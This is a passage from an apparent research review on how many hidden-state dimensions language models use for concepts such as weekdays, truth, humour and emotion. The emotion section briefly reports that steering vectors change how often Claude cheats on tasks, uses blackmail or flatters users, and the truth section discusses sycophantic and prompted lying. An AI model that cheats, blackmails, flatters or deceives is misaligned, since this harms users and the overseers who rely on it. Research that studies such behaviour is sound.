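A two-dimensional representation is reducible if it combines two independent yes/no properties. For example, one coordinate could be 1 for jokes and −1 for other texts, and the other could be 1 for formal wording and −1 for informal wording. If jokes are formal as often as other texts are, the coordinates are independent, so the plane contains two one-dimensional features.

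For the circle of weekdays, by contrast, knowing a day's position along one axis narrows down its position along the other, however we rotate the axes. Engels and colleagues measure this dependence as mutual information, the number of bits we learn about one coordinate from knowing the other, and take the smallest value over all rotations. This minimum is 0 for the independent yes/no properties and about 1.95 bits for seven equally likely points spaced evenly around a circle. For the weekdays in GPT-2, they measured 0.95 bits.

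They also had to relax the second condition, because a line through any two of seven exact points contains two sevenths of the data. Their index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line, and it was 48% for the weekdays. Irreducibility is therefore a matter of degree in practice. When the researchers ranked 1,000 groups of sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 by the two measures combined, the circle for weekdays came 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th. They do not know why they found so few other interpretable groups.

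The result also depends on the choice of texts. Suppose that half the texts are jokes, and that 80% of jokes but only 20% of other texts are informal. The smallest mutual information for the joke and formality coordinates is then 0.28 bits instead of 0, although the plane still contains the same two properties. A researcher testing whether humour splits should therefore balance the texts first.

The definition is purely statistical, so Engels and colleagues tested separately whether models use the circle. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. They then moved the hidden state at the word "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. When they tried other positions in the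 plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell on the side of Monday closer to Tuesday.

In the autoencoder's reconstruction, the circle's radius varies with a third direction, which the researchers describe as intensity, so the shape is closer to a cone. Counting three dimensions would be correct, but together they would still represent one concept.

### One quantity on a curve

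Even a quantity that varies only from low to high can take up several dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the current line.

The researchers averaged the hidden states after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and their first six principal components capture 95% of the variance. Replacing only the part of the hidden state in this six-dimensional subspace changed where the model broke the line. Deleting the subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Yet a linear regression, which uses a single direction, predicted the count from the hidden states after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 is perfect).

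A half circle shows how both results can be true. Let a quantity $\theta$ be spread evenly from 0 to 180 degrees, and let the hidden state be $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The first coordinate falls as $\theta$ rises, so a linear regression can predict $\theta$ from it with an $R^2$ of 0.986. The second coordinate adds nothing to the regression, because it rises and then falls by the same amount. But it still accounts for 16% of the hidden state's variance, so the 95% threshold rank is 2.

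Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, while a separate perpendicular direction for each count would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through only a few dimensions keeps the counts distinct.

A model could also use several dimensions to represent a single graded social property such as formality. An accurate regression on formality ratings would not rule this out. A better check is to average the hidden states at each rating level and see whether the averages lie on a straight line. If they lie on a curve, the model may be using several dimensions for one scale.

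### Why counting features is not counting dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues also found ten sparse autoencoder-style features for the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and usually two were active at once. The character count can therefore be described with one parameter, about six linear dimensions or ten features.

Engels and colleagues explain why this happens. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for each feature that is active. With only two directions for a circle, it would need both of them for most points. With many directions around the circle, it can use the nearest one alone. If $n$ directions are evenly spaced, the nearest is at most $180/n$ degrees away, and the largest error is the sine of that angle:

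| Features around the circle | Largest error, as a share of the radius | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38% | 2 |
| 16 | 20% | 2 |
| 32 | 10% | 2 |

A larger dictionary has room for more of these directions, and each doubling roughly halves the error. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. The new features can also divide a concept by context. Gurnee and colleagues found the same family of counting features in dictionaries of different sizes, but some had split by line width.

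The number of features whose descriptions mention a concept therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Engels and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping features whose directions have high cosine similarity and examining the space each group spans. All 32 features in the last row would together span two dimensions. The grouping still depends on the choice of cosine threshold, since changing it can merge two groups or split one.

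### Transfer between datasets

To find out whether puns and satire share a direction, we can train a probe on puns and test it on satire without retraining. If it works about as well as a probe trained on satire, the two datasets share a usable direction, but a failure to transfer is harder to interpret.

Suppose that puns differ from plain texts by (1, 2) on average and satire by (1, −2), with equal and independent variation in both numbers. The best probe for puns has weights (1, 2). It scores satire 3 points lower than plain text on average, because 1×1 + 2×(−2) = −3. The cosine of the two mean differences is −0.6. Yet a probe with weights (1, 0) scores both kinds of humour above plain text on average. The failed transfer shows that the pun probe relies on something that does not carry over to satire, but it does not rule out a dimension that both kinds of humour share.

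Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern for truth in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others, but were close to chance (AUC about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements counted as lies. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best separate probe.

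Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, but the joint probe is weaker evidence for a general direction than it seems, because it could succeed by adding up a separate direction for each dataset, like the earlier probe for twenty kinds of humour. The researchers suggest this as a possible explanation for their steering results in a smaller Llama model. In that model, most of the narrow directions slightly increased the preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly reduced it. A stronger test would be to train a probe on all the datasets but one and test it on the one left out.

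The relabelled statements also show how one word can cover two concepts. A probe trained on them had an AUC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance. This makes sense if "lying" meant breaking the user's expectation in one dataset and saying something false in the others. How much different types of lie share a representation can also change during training. Probes trained on four of the ordinary types had an AUC of 0.74 on the agreeable lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. Researchers similarly disagree over whether a model's refusal of requests follows one direction or several.

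Ordinary cosines are a poor guide to transfer because they count every dimension equally, including those in which hidden states barely vary. Ying and colleagues weight the dimensions by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test texts can differ greatly from the cosine between their weights. Suppose the probes' inputs are two independent numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and their weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine is −0.8, so the probes seem nearly opposite. But their scores have a correlation of 0.83, because both depend mostly on the first number.

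The weighted cosine predicted the AUC of transfer between datasets with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Some of this accuracy is unsurprising, because any probe whose scores closely follow those of a nearly perfect probe on a dataset will also do well on that dataset. The weighted cosine is therefore better seen as a summary of how two probes behave on certain texts than as independent evidence that they detect the same concept.

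### Truth and negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave truth a specific number of dimensions: at least two. They used true and false statements on six topics, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", along with versions containing "not". For Llama-3-8B, they took the hidden state of the last token at layer 12 and approximated it as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

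Here $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. True and false statements therefore differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$ when they are affirmative and by $2(t_G - t_P)$ when they are negated. This explains why, in earlier work, probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ separated true from false statements in both groups, with an AUC of 0.98.

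To count the dimensions, the researchers subtracted each topic's average and then averaged the true and the false statements separately. This left twelve vectors for each type of statement. With affirmative statements alone, the first principal component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements added, two components were needed to explain a little over 60%. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no large third component.

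The experimental design largely explains why the researchers found two dimensions. Affirmative and negated statements have one mean difference each, and two vectors span at most two dimensions. A probe for truth still needs only $t_G$, while removing truth from both groups takes two dimensions, as in the earlier example with jokes in formal and informal text. The lack of a third component is more informative, because "and" and "or" could each have added a dimension. However, the researchers do not claim that two is the maximum, and true and false statements about cities remained linearly separable after they removed the plane.

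The plane seems to contain two concepts under Engels and colleagues' definition. The product $\tau p$ is 1 for both the true sentence "Paris is in France" and the false sentence "Paris is not in France". It is −1 when the sentence pairs Paris with the wrong country. So $t_P$ varies with whether the statement would be true without any "not". If the four combinations of true or false and affirmative or negated are equally common, $\tau$ and $\tau p$ are independent, so the plane splits into whether the sentence is true and whether the pairing is correct.

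Later results on different layers fit this interpretation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked the negated ones almost perfectly backwards, scoring false statements above true ones. We would expect this if the model had already matched the city with the country but had not yet processed the "not". At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers $t_G$ dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional plane is probably a stage in the model's processing. They attribute the early directions to surface features such as negation, but whether the city and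 country match explains the reversal at least as well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

Truth directions also changed with the prompt and the task. When Poulis and colleagues added the question "Is the following correct?", the probes for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those trained without it. The cosines were not corrected for noise or covariance, so they may exaggerate the change, but transfer between the two prompts also dropped sharply in some layers. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city statements. The five-city statements were longer as well as harder, so difficulty may not be the only cause. The study covers four models with 2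 to 9 billion parameters and does not compare the probes with the models' own answers.

### Truth and what the model knows

Vicidomini proposes that the number of dimensions depends on whether the model knows the facts in question. The study uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts the hidden states at the final full stop, and takes the first singular direction of the differences. It then compares this direction with a linear probe trained on the full hidden states. These are the AUCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B on held-out pairs:

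| Facts | First singular direction | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 from the CounterFact dataset | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact statements. Vicidomini interprets the gaps as a sign that truth is concentrated in one direction for facts the model has learned and spread over more directions for facts it has not.

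The gap shows only how much better a trained direction is than the first singular direction. It doesn't measure the number of dimensions, because the linear probe also uses only one direction. The difference between 0.051 and 0.062 is small. Vicidomini puts the sampling error of a single AUC at about 0.022 for 250 pairs, and the well-known set has only 45. The gap for the mixed set is much larger, and different kinds of facts plausibly have somewhat different truth directions. But that has more to do with the variety of the facts than with the model's knowledge of them.

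Vicidomini repeated the CounterFact comparison on 14 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and reports that within each model family, the gap shrinks as the share of known facts rises. The study's own figures show this for the two Llama-3.2 models, where the gap falls from 0.141 to 0.118 as the share rises from 36% to 42%, but they show the opposite for two other families. In the Gemma family, the gap rose from 0.007 to 0.098 as the share rose from 34% to 36%. In the Granite family, it rose slightly, from 0.144 to 0.150, as the share rose from 26% to 34%. The measure of knowledge is also rough, since a fact counts as known only if the expected words appear within eight tokens.

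Punctuation had a larger effect than the difference between well-known facts and CounterFact. Removing the final full stop reduced the average gap across six models from 0.094 to 0.016. The last token was then the word that made the statement true or false, so the measurement partly reflected which word it was.

A fairer test would divide pairs about one kind of fact, such as capital cities, by whether the model can complete them correctly. It would then compare the ranks of the two groups, using equal numbers of pairs and correcting for noise. Without that correction, unknown facts could seem to need more dimensions only because their truth signal is weaker.

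## Humour

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have measured how many dimensions of a language model's hidden states represent humour, whether with probes, removal or interventions. The counts for harmfulness and truth cannot be used as estimates for humour, because they depended heavily on the texts, the layer and the method. But researchers have fitted directions to funny words, trained joke detectors, tested when models complete puns and found sparse autoencoder features that seem related to humour. This work shows what could make a count misleading and what a better experiment would need.

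### What a humour direction could track

A mean difference between jokes and other texts could reflect at least four things, and the examples below would tell them apart.

| The direction tracks | Scores high | Scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the writer is joking | A joke that nobody laughs at | A misprint that happens to be funny |
| Whether readers find the text funny | The funny misprint | The failed joke |
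| Whether the model is about to joke | A set-up, just before the punchline | A finished joke followed by a serious question |
| Surface signs of jokes | A serious quiz question with its answer | A deadpan joke that looks like a news report |

People agree about some of these much more than others. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement scores from many studies, where 1 is perfect agreement. Three trained coders scored 0.82 when noting whether television scenes contained parody, while three comedians scored 0.19 when rating the originality of 240 jokes. The gap is large, though the scores come from different formulas and an original joke isn't necessarily funny. Intention can also be unclear. In a study of 332 viewers, whether they took the comedian Stephen Colbert's satire as sincere depended on their political ideology.

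### Two readings of one sentence

According to incongruity theory, the best-known explanation of humour, a joke leads the audience towards one reading and then introduces a second that clashes with it. In many versions, the audience must also resolve the clash by seeing how both readings fit. "The dangerous iPhone was arrested and charged with battery" works because "battery" is both a crime and a part of a phone. Superiority theory traces laughter to feeling superior to the joke's target, and relief theory traces it to a release of tension.

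If incongruity theory is right, a text is a joke because of how two of its readings relate, and those readings differ from joke to joke. A model might represent both readings and a summary signal that the text is a joke. That signal could be the same for every joke and contain neither reading.

An invented example shows how this would affect the count. Take 200 puns and their literal rewordings, and let the difference between the hidden states of pair $i$ be

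$$d_i = f + r_i,$$

where $f$ is the shared signal, with length 1, and $r_i$ is the pun's extra reading, with length 3. All the readings are perpendicular to one another and to $f$. Averaging the 200 differences leaves $f$ intact but shrinks the squared length of the readings' part from 9 to 9/200, or 0.045. The mean difference therefore has a cosine of 0.98 with $f$, although $f$ accounts for only 10% of the squared length of each pair's difference. The participation ratio of the 200 differences is 67, and their 95% threshold rank is 189.

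The intervention dimension would depend on what the researcher asks the model. Adding $f$ to a literal sentence might be enough to make the model answer "yes" to "Is this a joke?", but it would not give the model a second meaning to explain. Transferring the explanations as well would require a subspace that also contains the readings, which would take about 200 dimensions here. Real puns would need fewer, since many play on the same subjects, such as money or food.

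Models' explanations of puns are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), a survey of research on generating and explaining humour, describes a 2024 study in which most models could identify the punning word. But when the pun relied on similar sounds, as with "shellfish" and "selfish", most had difficulty naming the other meaning. Such a model may have a signal that a sentence contains a pun without representing the pun's other meaning. Or it may only detect that "shellfish" is an odd word in its sentence, which requires no humour signal.

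Surprise alone is a poor proxy for incongruity. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) studied jokes from six models and found that harmful cues increased the models' uncertainty about what came next, but also made a harmful punchline more expected for some models. A direction that tracks improbable words would therefore miss some jokes, and would also respond to many sentences that are strange but not funny.

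*Jokes Aside* points out that accurate humour detection also neither confirms nor refutes a theory of how humour works. It cites a transformer that compares the sentences of a text with one another and reached F1 scores of 0.982 and 0.869 (out of 1) on this task. The paper instead proposes measuring the distance between a joke's two meanings, which tests incongruity more directly.

### Funny words

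The oldest humour directions come from word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. In 2017, Engelthaler and Hills collected humour ratings for about five thousand words and found that people consistently consider some funnier than others. *Humor in Word Embeddings* (2019) used linear regression to predict such ratings from 300-dimensional embeddings. It also predicted six features that might make a word funny, including how colloquial, insulting or funny-sounding it is.

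The researchers tested each regression on words left out of its training data. With embeddings trained on news text, the predictions for colloquial words and for insults correlated above 0.5 with the true labels. All six features correlated positively with humour ratings, and funny-sounding words had the highest correlation. For these correlations with humour, the researchers used the average ratings of 216 words and gave every other word a rating of −1. The correlations therefore partly reflect which words were among the 216, as well as how funny people found them.

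A linear direction predicted word length with a correlation of 0.518, about as well as linear directions predicted some of the humour features. But word length correlated only weakly with the humour ratings (−0.126), so a property can be easy to read from the vectors and have little to do with humour. The regression for humour also uses a single direction by construction.

These results don't carry over directly to jokes. No word in "The banker was demoralised because he had lost his interest" is funny by itself. The humour comes from the combination of "banker" and "interest", which a fixed vector for each word cannot represent.

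### Matched pairs and what they leave uncontrolled

If all the jokes in a dataset come from a joke website and all the other texts from newspapers, a probe can succeed by detecting the source instead of humour. In 2019, Robert West and Eric Horvitz avoided this problem with an online game in which players changed as few words as possible in a satirical headline to make it pass as serious. For example, "BP ready to resume oil spilling" becomes serious when "drilling" replaces "spilling". The two headlines have the same format and nearly the same topic and length.

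Averaging over many such pairs would still leave any property besides humour that the satirical versions share. Satirical headlines tend to be less plausible than serious ones, so the mean difference could be a direction for implausibility. Checking for this would require a third version of each headline that is as implausible as the satirical one but not funny.

When jokes share a template, a proposed humour direction may track the template instead of the humour. Zangari and Marcuzzo's edited puns are a good test for this. When an edit removes the double meaning but keeps the template, the score of a direction that tracks double meanings should fall, while the score of one that tracks the template should barely change.

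Offensive content confounds ratings of funniness. Dogra and colleagues found that stereotypical or toxic jokes received average humour scores 10% to 21% higher than other jokes. Stereotypical jokes were also 11% to 28% more common among the jokes that an automatic, model-based measure marked as funny. In a separate test with satire, people showed a similar but weaker tendency, of up to 10%. A direction fitted to such scores may partly track offensiveness, especially if the scores came from another model.

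Datasets with several types of joke bring further problems. *Decoders Laugh as Loud as Encoders* (2025) sorts English jokes into absurdity, dark humour, irony, wordplay and social commentary, and adds a class of ordinary sentences. It tests how well different kinds of language model can assign these labels, and assumes that a model understands jokes if it classifies them well. But a dark joke can also be a pun, so giving each joke a single label hides some of the overlap between types. The types also differ in subject, so a classifier could recognise much dark humour from mentions of death and much social commentary from mentions of politics.

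A linear probe for these six classes can use at most five dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas's search for the smallest sufficient projection would show whether fewer are enough. If three were enough, that would not prove that humour has three dimensions, because the probe might be separating the texts by topic. Running the same search on serious texts about the same topics would show how many of the dimensions come from topic.

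### When models complete a pun

Neural Mechanics' *Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?*, a demonstration project for a course at Northeastern University (2026), is the most detailed test of puns in context. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT expanded a few unfinished puns into a set of about a thousand. The models rated one another's jokes, and Claude tried to fix the weak ones. Editing by hand reduced the set to 205 puns.

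The project gave five Llama models each pun without its last word and collected 21 completions per model. Many of the results depended on how predictable the pun word was from the rest of the sentence. For 24 puns, every model gave the pun word, as in "break the ice", because hardly any other word would fit. For 88 puns, almost no completion was a pun. For example, every model wrote that the tailor who won his court case had an excellent "lawyer", and none used the pun word "suit".

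This does not show that the models had missed the double meaning. "Lawyer" is a sensible continuation, and nothing in the sentence asks for a joke. The project therefore selected 50 of these 88 puns and placed two other sentences before each of them. In one version, the two sentences ended in puns, and in the other, they ended in literal words. The unfinished sentence that followed was identical. The table combines the project's first test with the results in *Experiments*, its more detailed report:

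| Model | Puns, all 205 sentences | Puns after literal sentences | Puns after punning sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 8% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 36% | 14% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 14% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 41% | 22% | 64% |

The punning context raised the number of puns from 11 to 32 out of 50 in the largest model, but only from 4 to 5 in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the change was specific to puns rather than a general increase in odd words, since the share of completions that were neither puns nor sensible literal words was 12% in both contexts.

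The project concludes that the two small models are largely "pun-blind" and that a sharp transition occurs between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The evidence for a sharp transition is weak because the project tested no models between those sizes, and the effect may grow gradually. The small models may also be able to recognise a finished pun even if they cannot produce one, but the project did not test whether they can.

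Memorisation is another concern. Bau (2026) pointed out in a course lecture that a larger model has read more text and may have seen a joke before. The comparison between contexts is stronger evidence because the sentence to complete is the same in both, but a joking context might make a memorised joke easier to retrieve. Testing the models on puns written after their training would help to rule this out.

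The experiment offers a good way to look for a direction that indicates the model is about to produce a joke. A researcher could compare the hidden states at the last token before the missing word when the earlier context contains puns and when it is literal. The current sentence would be identical in both cases and would not yet contain a punchline. The direction would need testing on other kinds of jokes, since it might track only the tendency to continue a list of puns.

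### A first look at the hidden states

The project's page lists the internal representation of puns as a next step, but Bau showed preliminary results in the same lecture in February 2026. He completed each sentence once with a pun and once with a literal word, took the hidden states at the final full stop, and calculated the mean difference between the two groups. The groups were furthest apart at about layer 27. A plot of the first principal components showed some separation between the groups.

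A student objected that the two sentences ended in different words, "thinner" and "paint", and that the hidden state at the full stop could contain information about the last word. Bau thought the pun words would look like any other words in isolation, but he agreed that the separation could have another cause. He also recommended calculating the mean difference on half the data and measuring the separation on the rest. Another student suggested repeating the analysis on a small model that rarely completes puns, which he had not yet done. If the small model separated the two groups equally well, the separation would have little to do with the larger model's ability to produce puns.

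The plot is weak evidence of the number of dimensions. The first principal components may mainly reflect the subjects of the sentences, and a direction that separates the puns perfectly could lie outside them.

Northeastern University's *Week 4*, a class exercise based on the project, has students compute a "pun direction" at several layers and test it on new examples. The extension question is whether different types of humour have different directions. This is directly relevant to how many dimensions models use for humour, but the exercise contains no results, and there seems to be no later work on the project's hidden states.

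### Humour features in sparse autoencoders

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring sparse autoencoder features, lists a feature at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B that makes words such as "humor", "comedy", "laughs" and "satire" more likely. The feature is active on 1.2% of tokens. Neuronpedia also lists a feature at layer 21 of the same model that promotes almost the same words.

People use these words to talk about humour, as in a serious review of a comedy film, but jokes seldom contain them, and the pun about the iPhone has none. The features may therefore track the topic of comedy rather than the presence of a joke, or they may track both, since jokes often appear near comments about how funny they are.

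Some humour-related features can only track individual words. Neuronpedia lists a feature in GPT-2 Small that strongly promotes "jokes", "joke" and "laughs". It reads the model's vectors just before the first layer, where attention has not yet brought in information from other tokens, so it can respond to the word "joke" but not to a joke that spans several words.

Automatic descriptions often blur this difference. For one feature at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, one language model's description on Neuronpedia is "puns or wordplay in text", and another's is instances of the word "pun" and its variants. For a feature at layer 9, the two descriptions are "mentions of jokes" and "instances of humor or jokes". A researcher could test which description is correct by comparing a feature's activity on puns that contain no humour vocabulary with its activity on serious essays about puns.

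Counting the features whose descriptions mention "humour" would combine features for jokes with features for discussions of jokes. It could also count the same direction several times, because a direction can persist across layers. Feature splitting within a layer would inflate the count further.

### Recognising, explaining and producing jokes

Research on humour in AI distinguishes recognition, understanding and generation, according to *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?*, an article in the University of Bern's online magazine, uniAKTUELL. Models already recognise formulaic jokes, such as "knock, knock" jokes, relatively well. Results on explaining jokes are more mixed. *Who's Laughing Now?* reports that long jokes based on incongruity and jokes that need specialised topical knowledge are even harder for models to explain than sound-based puns.

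Models may use still other mechanisms to produce jokes. *HumorRank* (2026) ranks nine models by having a Llama model judge their jokes in pairs. The judge also tags each winning joke with categories from the General Theory of Verbal Humour, which describes jokes by components such as the clash of ideas, the situation, the target and the language. The judge often tagged jokes by strong general models such as GPT-5 for incongruity and conciseness, while weaker models relied more on wordplay. These tags come from only one model, but they suggest that a direction found using only puns could miss much of what strong models do when they write jokes.

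A model's answers to a questionnaire do not reveal how many dimensions it uses to represent humour. In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, Münker gave six models a psychological questionnaire that measures four styles of humour in people. None of the models' answers reproduced the four styles, although samples of human participants gave very consistent patterns. This result describes how the answers vary together. The same hidden states could produce different patterns of answers if the questions were worded differently, so the number of styles found this way, whether four or any other number, would not be the number of dimensions the model uses for humour.

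### An experiment that could give a number

A direct measurement would begin with sentences in which the same words appear with and without a joke. The pun "The dieter went to the paint store to get thinner" needs both the dieter and the paint store. If we replace either one, by sending a painter to the paint store or the dieter to the gym, "thinner" has only one natural meaning. With a fourth sentence about a painter at the gym, we can calculate

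$$d = h_{\text{dieter, store}} - h_{\text{painter, store}} - h_{\text{dieter, gym}} + h_{\text{painter, gym}},$$

where each $h$ is the hidden state at the full stop. Any part of the hidden state that depends only on the person or only on the place cancels. So does the effect of the word "thinner", which answers the student's objection. What remains depends on the combination, as incongruity theory requires.

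If the four hidden states have equal and independent errors, the squared error of $d$ is twice that of an ordinary pair's difference, so the researcher needs twice as many examples for the same precision. Part of $d$ could also come from the unusual pairing of a dieter with a paint store rather than from humour. A second set, in which the dieter goes to the paint store to get brushes, would show how much of $d$ comes from that pairing alone.

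The experiment would need several types of joke, because puns cannot represent all humour. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) offers a dataset that ranges from traditional puns to topical jokes. Satirical headlines could also be used, and they already have serious counterparts. Another possible source is the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, where entrants write deliberately terrible opening sentences for novels. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) models the humour in these sentences. The serious versions should match the jokes in length, punctuation and format, and offensive jokes should be equally common at every level of funniness.

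Funniness itself needs many raters. In the study of comedians, the average correlation between two raters was 0.24. If ratings of funniness agree equally poorly, the reliability of an average over $n$ raters is

$$\frac{0.24\,n}{1 + 0.24\,(n-1)}.$$

The average rating has a reliability of 0.49 with three raters and 0.80 with 13. Even a perfect probe can be expected to correlate with that average no higher than the square root of the reliability, which is 0.70 with three raters and 0.90 with 13. With few raters, a probe could fall well short of a correlation of 1 even if the model represented funniness along a single direction. A researcher could mistake this shortfall for a sign that humour needs more dimensions.

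Researchers should count the dimensions by swapping subspaces of increasing size between jokes and their serious versions, using distributed alignment search to choose the subspace of each size. Steering and erasure cannot establish the count, because both can succeed whether the model uses one dimension or eight, as *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) points out in a study of how models represent whether an answer is correct. For correctness in GPT-2, distributed alignment search worked best with five dimensions, while a method that chose directions by their covariance with the labels worked best with three. The count for humour will probably also vary somewhat with the method, even in a careful study.

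The researcher would run the search separately for each behaviour, such as answering whether a text is a joke, rating how funny it is, and completing a pun. For each one, the search would use some types of joke and leave out others. Testing the resulting subspaces on the types left out would distinguish a shared humour signal from a collection of separate cues. With invented numbers, six types in the search and one left out, the shares of the whole-state effect might look like this:

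| What the model uses | 1 dimension, types in the search | 6 dimensions, types in the search | 1 dimension, type left out | 6 dimensions, type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared signal | 90% | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| Six separate cues | 20% | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| A shared signal and separate cues | 55% | 90% | 50% | 52% |

In the last case, one dimension transfers to new types of humour, while the other five help only with the types used to find them. Reporting "six dimensions" without the results for the held-out type would hide this difference. Holding out each type in turn would show whether the result depends on one unusual type, such as sound-based puns.

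Bau stressed that researchers cannot study a behaviour in a model that lacks it. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the punning context produced one additional pun in 50, so there is almost no effect for a subspace swap to recover. Studying pun completion would need one of the larger Llama models, or new examples that a smaller model can complete. A smaller model might still be suitable for studying recognition if it can tell the puns from their matched serious versions.

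## Emotion and personality traits

Researchers usually label sentiment as positive or negative, so a linear probe for it uses one dimension in any model. But a linear probe for 171 emotions could use up to 170 dimensions, so if a few were enough, that would be evidence about how the model represents emotion.

### From one sentiment direction to a plane

In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next byte of text and found a single neuron in it that tracked sentiment, as Hollowell (2026) recounts in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. In 2023, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* identified a direction running from negative to positive sentiment and reported that removing it eliminated most of a model's above-chance accuracy on film reviews.

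Psychologists often describe emotions on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Excitement is pleasant with high arousal, and sadness is unpleasant with low arousal. Fear and anger are both unpleasant with high arousal, so they lie close together on these scales. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) note that the scales traditionally describe a background state called core affect, which becomes a particular emotion only when a person attributes it to a cause and names it. The theory therefore does not imply that two numbers can tell all emotions apart.

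### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The largest study of emotion in a language model is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". They ran the stories through the same model and averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They subtracted the average over all emotions from each emotion's average, so there was no shared neutral baseline that could create a dominant direction. They then removed the directions that accounted for half the variance in a set of emotionally neutral transcripts.

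The first principal component of the 171 vectors explained about 26% of their variance and the second about 15%. Human participants in a 1977 study had rated 45 of the emotions for valence and arousal. Across these emotions, the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

The vectors also reflected meaning that no single word expresses. When a user claimed to have taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol instead of 1,000 mg, the hidden states moved along the "terrified" vector in late layers but showed no systematic difference in early layers.

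Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by asking the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, a rating based on pairwise results, as in chess. They then steered the model by adding an emotion vector, scaled to half the hidden states' average length, at the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the size of the effect correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences without steering.

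These experiments show that the vectors can change the model's choices, but they provide little evidence about the number of dimensions. A preference score is a single number, and 35 vectors that differed only in valence could produce the same pattern. The researchers also report that the vectors influence how often the model cheats on tasks, uses blackmail or flatters users. These behaviours could show that more than valence matters if two emotions with equal valence affected them differently.

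### Valence replicates better than arousal

Hollowell repeated the vector analysis, but not the steering, on Gemma-2-27B, a Google model trained only to continue text, using 205,200 new stories that Claude wrote to the same design. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used only nine stories per emotion, but compared two sets, one written by each of the models studied. Sun and colleagues used Reddit comments written by people, each labelled with one of 27 emotions.

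The table gives the first component's correlation with valence and the second component's correlation with arousal. For Sun and colleagues, the arousal figure is the strongest correlation between arousal and any single component.

| Study | Model | Emotions | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma-2-27B | 171 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
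| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 171 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
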